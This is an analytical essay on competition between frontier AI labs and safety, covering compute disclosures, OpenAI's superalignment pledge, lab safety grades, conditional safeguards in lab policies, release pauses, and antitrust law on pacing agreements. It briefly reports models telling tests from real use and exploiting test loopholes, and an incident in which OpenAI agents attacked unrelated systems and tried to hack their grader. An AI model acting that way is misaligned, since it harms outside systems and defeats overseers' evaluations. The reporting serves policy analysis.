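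The share of compute that a lab reports spending on safety depends on what it counts as safety and what it divides by. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of the disclosure they would like labs to make. Capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, other research such as safety takes 4 percent, and the filters that screen customers' requests take another 4 percent. Safety research is then 4 percent of all compute but about 6 percent of research compute. Counting the filters as safety raises its share of all compute to 8 percent. A lab could truthfully publish any of these three figures.

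How a lab's spending divides between capability and safety also depends on what counts as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a lab does as capability work would be easy to enforce but would give labs no reason to move compute to safety. They propose a narrower definition that errs towards calling doubtful work capability research, because a company under a limit would relabel whatever capability work it could.

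Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose to publish compute shares partly because outsiders can check them more easily than most other figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. This comes close to admitting that rivals affect how it divides its compute. But it is a prediction by an interested party, and one week of figures can't show a trend to check it against.

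Staff and publication counts are no better as measures of investment. Nobody publishes headcounts that can be compared across labs, and the blogger's count of safety papers ignored how much work each paper took.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and shorter testing

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to the effort, spread over four years. The pledge did not cover compute acquired later, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If a lab with 100 units of compute sets aside 20 and then grows to 400, those 20 units are 5 percent of the new total.

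In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that the team had struggled to get compute. That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised share.

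The timing is consistent with the idea that a lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. OpenAI made the pledge when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and the team broke up as rivals were catching up. But OpenAI's board had also dismissed Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever's support, and reinstated him within days. That conflict might have ended the team regardless of what rivals did. Serving ChatGPT's customers also required the same chips the researchers needed, and would have even without rivals.

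In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. This is the most direct testimony that rivalry cut safety work at a frontier lab, though it comes from unnamed people at one company.

OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, and the new safety framework it published that month relies on automated tests supplemented by deeper reviews, according to The Decoder. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but good tests became harder to design in this period. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so a careful tester would probably have wanted more time.

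### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported. xAI, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral failed.

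No company earned more than a C− for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of very capable AI. In December 2025, every company received a D or an F in this category (Fortune, 2025), so the best lab has improved slightly at most.

The three labs with the highest safety grades also have the three largest shares of business API spending, in the same order. This could be because laggards cut corners to catch up, as weak teams do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because richer labs have more money for safety staff, or because cautious customers prefer safer labs. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth weakens the corner-cutting explanation, since Meta is behind. The explanation based on money is weakened by xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, although SpaceX had become its wealthy parent company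 a few months earlier.

Grades also depend on what a company publishes, so a lab that did good work in private would score badly, and one that published an excellent plan and ignored it might score well for a while.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The labs' own policies contain the clearest written link between competition and safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they require. When it published the framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

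Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant lab takes them. The institute's reviewers have since urged the company to reverse its retreat from earlier pause commitments.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures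 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if careful labs stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

The policy makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The table includes a fourth case that the commitments don't cover.

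| Competitors' position | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
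| At least one close competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. But the racing models predict the most danger in the fourth case, which becomes more likely as labs are added. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 64 percent with two rivals and 33 percent with five. More rivals also make it harder to be sure of a lead, especially when labs hide their best results from each other.

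Competition does not fully explain the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an insider who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite, adds that the old policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. So the earlier promise was weaker than many readers had assumed. Experience may also explain some of the change, since Anthropic found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid.

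The institute's reviewers were more critical, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors' behaviour. None of the four has to prove that a rival's carelessness is the real reason for relaxing a safeguard, so a lab could use these clauses to justify a decision it wanted to make anyway.

### Two models held back

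In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The company reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

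Anthropic seemed to be ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A lab with such a lead can wait two months without losing many customers, so the episode fits the models in which a lab with a long lead loses little by being cautious.

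At least three other explanations fit as well:

- **The danger was easy to see.** Anthropic's business customers run the software that the model could attack, so a general release could have harmed the people who pay it. A lab without a lead might have done the same.
- **Anthropic may have been short of chips.** A limited release avoids serving an expensive model to everyone at once.
- **Caution can be good publicity.** A model too dangerous to sell freely sounds like a very good model, and the selected organisations were probably valuable customers.

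The end of the restriction fits both explanations. Anthropic released Fable 5 once it had safeguards, as a cautious lab would. Two months was also long enough for rivals to start closing the gap, which is when a lab worried about its lead would release.

The second case is stronger evidence of restraint because it came after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and new shareholders would normally press a company to keep releasing models. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind the announcement, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

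Pausing releases is different from pausing development, however. Anthropic has said it would halt development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. A lab that stops releasing models but keeps using them for research loses sales but does not necessarily slow down, and may even free some chips for research. Anthropic also announced the pause after leading labs had publicly called for a slowdown, so it may have expected others to follow.

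### How weak the causal evidence is

Nobody has isolated the effect of competition on capability or safety at frontier labs, because there are only a handful of labs and almost everything that might matter has changed at once. Since 2023 the labs have gained rivals, money, customers, better chips and new training methods, and their models have become more dangerous. Even a monopoly should do more safety work as its models become more dangerous, so a rise in safety spending would not prove that competition helps. A fall in testing time could also have causes other than competition.

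The evidence also comes mostly from the companies involved. Anthropic appears so often because it publishes the most, and a less open lab might have cut its safety work without outsiders noticing. The people who describe pressure from rivals have their own reasons to do so. Departing employees may want to explain a dispute, and executives may prefer to blame competitors for their own choices.

We give some weight to the testing reports and the conditional clauses because both cite competition as a reason, and the clauses do so in the labs' own words. They make it fairly likely that competition from close rivals weakens some safeguards, but they do not show by how much, or whether a market with three labs would be safer than one with six.

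If several labs published audited monthly figures for the shares of their compute spent on safety and capability research, researchers could check whether a lab moved chips from safety to capability in the weeks after a rival released a better model. Comparing the same lab before and after the release would control for many differences between companies, but not for the effect of learning from the rival's model what was possible.

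## What would mergers, agreements or common rules change?

A legal limit that binds every lab would probably do the most to slow an AI race, and it would leave the labs free to compete on price. The United States has no such law. Since September 2026 the leading labs have moved towards looser forms of cooperation, and four of their customers have sued over this cooperation. A merger of two leading labs would also weaken the race, but customers would probably pay more and fewer people would control the technology.

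The table compares the likely effects of five measures. These are judgements based on theory and on other industries, since nobody has fully applied any of the measures to frontier AI.

| Measure | Pace of capability | Safety spending | Prices | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of two leading labs | Probably slower, unless pooled chips and staff outweigh the lost rivalry | More room for it, somewhat more reason | Higher | More concentrated |
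| Shared safety research | Little change, or slightly faster as the danger falls | Less duplication, so the total may fall while results improve | Little change | Little change if every lab can join |
| Agreement among labs to slow down | Slower while it lasts | More room for it, no obligation | Higher for a given quality than they would have been | May protect the current leaders |
| Legal limit on every lab | Slower if enforced | Rises if the law requires it | Higher for a given quality, though price competition continues | Depends on the design, and gives officials a say |
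| Publication of capability findings | Slower at the frontier, faster behind it | Less pressure to cut it | Lower as rivals copy | More widely spread |

### Mergers, shared research and publication

Competition law would probably block the merger that would weaken the race most. By Menlo Ventures' figures for business API spending, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise the HHI by 2 × 55 × 31 = 3,410 points. That is 34 times the increase at which US agencies presume that a merger enhances market power. If Google, with 9 percent of the same market, bought a lab with 2 percent, the HHI would rise by only 36 points.

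A merger between two trailing developers could make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows how capable each team is, the leader takes more risk as the runner-up gets closer. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its two rivals have 0.5 and 0.4. If the rivals merged and reached 0.65, the leader's advantage would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and it would halve its level of safety.

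Shared safety research can fund work that no lab would pay for alone. Suppose a new test for deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of four labs. Any lab that developed it alone would lose money, but each would gain $2.5 million if all four split the cost equally. Rival chipmakers shared costs in this way through the consortium SEMATECH.

Cooperation can also delay safety. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to hold back pollution controls. They had agreed to share patents on the equipment and to introduce it together, so no company had to fear that a rival would install something better first. The carmakers settled. AI labs could avoid similar delays if they shared their results but each stayed free to adopt stronger safeguards than the others.

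In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately slows the labs as much as a common rule does. Immediate publication would also cut what each lab earns from a discovery, so labs have a strong commercial reason to resist, as Anthropic did when it kept evidence out of METR's public assessment.

### September 2026: from an essay to an accord

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the weekend of 12 and 13 September, gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed three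 steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

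Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support because they are "legally challenging". He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Altman and Musk responded favourably. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Lehane did not expect to need an antitrust waiver. The same day, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of the requested exemptions. The customers filed their lawsuit on 18 September.

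The three labs were also planning a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the regulator that oversees American brokers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had already expected the industry and the administration to converge on something similar. The labs first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

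*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, explains why they changed course. It says the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

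The labs planned to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, explain how labs should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, since a unit of the Commerce Department already does some of that. The authority would lack much of FINRA's power. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it, while a lab could presumably leave a purely voluntary body if it disliked the rules.

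### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

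- Staff monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and it mentions possible future laws without committing anyone to them. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

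The accord sets no limit on speed and no minimum for safety spending, so it leaves the main causes of the race in place. A lab could follow all four layers and still double its pace. The audits' reliability also depends on who performs them. Avani Desai, whose firm sells such audits, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from strict rules on who may do them, but her question matters because a lab that can choose and pay its auditor may get the leniency that New York drivers got from their vehicle inspectors. The planned standards authority could help by accrediting auditors, although the labs would be founding that authority themselves.

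Londono (2026) takes a more favorable view of voluntary rules in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He welcomes a commitment by the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, though he finds other questions unanswered.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation in the sequel to his essay. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators since September. The labs have therefore made more progress on inspection than on limiting speed.

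### Why a pact on speed can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The firms can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

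An agreement to sell fewer goods is as suspect as one to raise prices, because scarcity pushes prices up. Slower improvement can hurt customers in a similar way. On the OECD's quality-adjusted index, AI that cost $100 in January 2024 cost about $20 by April 2026. Had the index fallen at half that rate, the same AI would have cost about $45. The $25 difference overstates what a slowdown at the frontier would cost customers, since cheaper chips and price wars explain part of the fall. But it shows why lawyers describe a joint pause as a possible "output restriction".

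The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes this argument. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an injunction and three times the customers' loss (treble damages). If a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $30 each, the loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million.

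The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They say Amodei made an offer in his essay, Altman accepted it in his reply and Lehane confirmed it in his remarks. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the labs knew about the legal risk. They do not allege that the labs' safety concerns are fake.

The case looks difficult to win. Several firms can support the same policy without having agreed on anything, and Lehane described work on safety, not a promise to go slower. A firm may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November. Customers would also have to show a loss, which is hard while models are improving quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports on the case only up to 3 October, when no judge had yet allowed the four to sue on behalf of all subscribers.

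Even a weak antitrust case can deter cooperation, because the possible damages are large. Labs that signed an actual timetable would face a stronger case, and they could not easily defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful.

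### What labs may already do together

Safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk if each lab remains free to choose its own speed. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for research and extended to production in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research projects by the rule of reason. If partners notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement and later lose an antitrust case, they owe actual damages instead of triple damages.

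A joint project to detect deceptive models would fit the Act well. The Act does not cover an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, unless the restriction protects secrets they have shared. It would therefore not cover a promise to do less capability research.

Labs can also warn each other about accidents. Lehane points to airlines, which may exchange sensitive safety information, and the Obama administration told companies that they could share information about cyberattacks. After the swarm incident, Amodei asked every lab to act as if it had happened to them, which they can do better if they know exactly what went wrong.

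A lab that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter stating whether the department would currently challenge it. Labs may also lobby Congress together for a binding limit on the pace of AI development, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in 1961, in a dispute between railroads and truckers. If Congress then ordered every lab to slow down, the labs would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement among themselves.

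In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would go further by giving AI labs antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation. In mid-September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, doubted that Congress could pass any AI bill soon. In November, antitrust experts were still debating the need for an exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write one, and most preferred agency guidance, which is easier to correct than a statute. One expert worried that balancing lost competition against safety would go beyond the agencies' competence and invite firms to offer other social goals as excuses.

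That objection applies more to a private pact than to a public rule. An elected legislature has a better claim to weigh slower progress against a lower risk of disaster than a judge or the companies that profit.

### A limit on speed or a ceiling on capability

Which lab a common rule favours depends on what the rule limits. Suppose the leading lab has a capability of 10, its rival has 7, and either can add 4 a year at full speed. A rule that limits each lab to adding 2 a year would keep them 3 points apart. A rule that caps capability at 10 and raises the cap by 2 a year would slow the leader but not the rival, which would catch up after 18 months.

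A leading lab should resist the ceiling more than the speed limit, because the speed limit protects its lead and the ceiling gives it up. The ceiling also removes one reason for caution, since evenly matched labs have more to gain from breaking the rule. It resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader has to wait for its rival.

Speed is also hard to measure. Kaplan found that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent progress, so a cap on the size of training runs would miss much of that progress. A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research would also cover experiments, but inspectors would need access to a lab's internal records to enforce it. Embedded evaluators could provide that access, which is why Amodei put them first.

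Common rules would raise safety spending only if they required it. A cap on capability research would free some chips for safety work, but a lab might use them to serve customers instead. Combining the cap with a minimum safety share would solve this problem, and in Gan's model the combination works far better than the safety share alone.

### Protection for incumbents

Critics first argue that the accord's compliance costs would burden small labs more than large ones. If its controls cost every lab $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in sales would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a newcomer with $100 million in sales would spend half.

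Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer, argues that the dominant labs want to write the rules for everyone else, and calls the result "a cartel by another name". Ferguson made the related point that regulation can keep newcomers out, and an exemption then lets the firms inside stop competing with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is winning. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the proposal was sure to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

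An agreement on the pace of development could also lead labs to coordinate on prices. To check that nobody is cheating, labs would need to know about each other's chips, training plans and release dates, and the same information would help them predict each other's costs and prices. If labs can no longer win customers with better models, they have to compete harder on price, which gives them a stronger motive to agree to stop competing on price too.

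Supporters answer that a rule can exempt small firms. According to Lawfare, a law and security website, Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for young companies that are not at the frontier. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require only the top labs to admit independent auditors. The standards authority would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round. This would lower their costs, but it may also leave them without a voice in standards they will have to meet once their models improve.

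Each lab could avoid sharing information with rivals by giving its records to an evaluator that reports only whether the lab is within the limit. An exemption could also be limited to named topics, require a government observer and expire after two years.

A proposal isn't necessarily wrong because a company profits from it. Seat-belt makers, for example, gain from seat-belt laws. Suspicion of the labs' motives is a good reason to keep the leading labs from drafting the thresholds and choosing the inspectors, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because a race without rules may also end with one lab far ahead if AI speeds up the leader's own research enough.

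### Concentrated power and shared failures

A common rule is easier to keep with few labs, but each lab then has more power. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's warning that AI companies were the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. They control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and some influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. His argument counts against a merger of the leading labs, including his own. It also counts against a regulator that keeps the number of labs small, because a government could more easily press two companies than ten to remove safeguards for its own purposes.

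Common standards have a similar drawback, because a mistake in a standard affects every lab that follows it. Suppose three labs are each about to release a model with the same dangerous flaw, and any one test misses it 20 percent of the time.

| | Chance that at least one lab releases the flaw | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 49% | 0.8% |
| One shared test | 20% | 20% |

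The shared test is safer if a single unsafe model could cause a catastrophe. Independent tests are safer if safe models can defend against an unsafe one, as when defenders use AI to find security holes before attackers do, because at least one lab will almost always catch the flaw. A sensible standard would set a minimum for every lab and let each lab add its own tests. This would also address part of the critics' complaint, since labs could still compete by being safer than the rule requires.

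### Developers outside the rule

An American rule would not bind Chinese labs, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and keep their pace while American labs slow to half speed. The gap would shrink by half a month every month and close after a year.

That may be too quick, because followers partly rely on what the leaders discover. If half of the Chinese labs' progress came from copying American methods, a slowdown in America would cut their speed by a quarter, so they would need two years. Publishing capability findings would speed them up. How much time a common rule can gain therefore depends on how well American labs keep their methods secret, and on whether American export controls keep the best chips scarce in China. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an understanding with China on safety.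 He opposes a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The United States and China have shown limited signs of cooperation. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. The hotline would not slow development, but it would let each government learn about dangers that threaten both. Secret progress would undermine coordinated pacing between countries, as it does between labs, and neither country has evaluators embedded in the other's labs.

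If a rule held back closed models, more customers would probably switch to open-weight ones, so some of the danger would shift to those models. Regulators could make foreign companies meet the same standards before selling in the United States, and could require American cloud companies to check the open models they host. Neither measure would stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own machines.

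Chips are the most practical point of control because training frontier models takes enormous numbers of them, and a few companies make and rent out nearly all of the best ones. A condition on renting large clusters would apply to a foreign lab that trains in American data centres, but not to one that trains only in its own.
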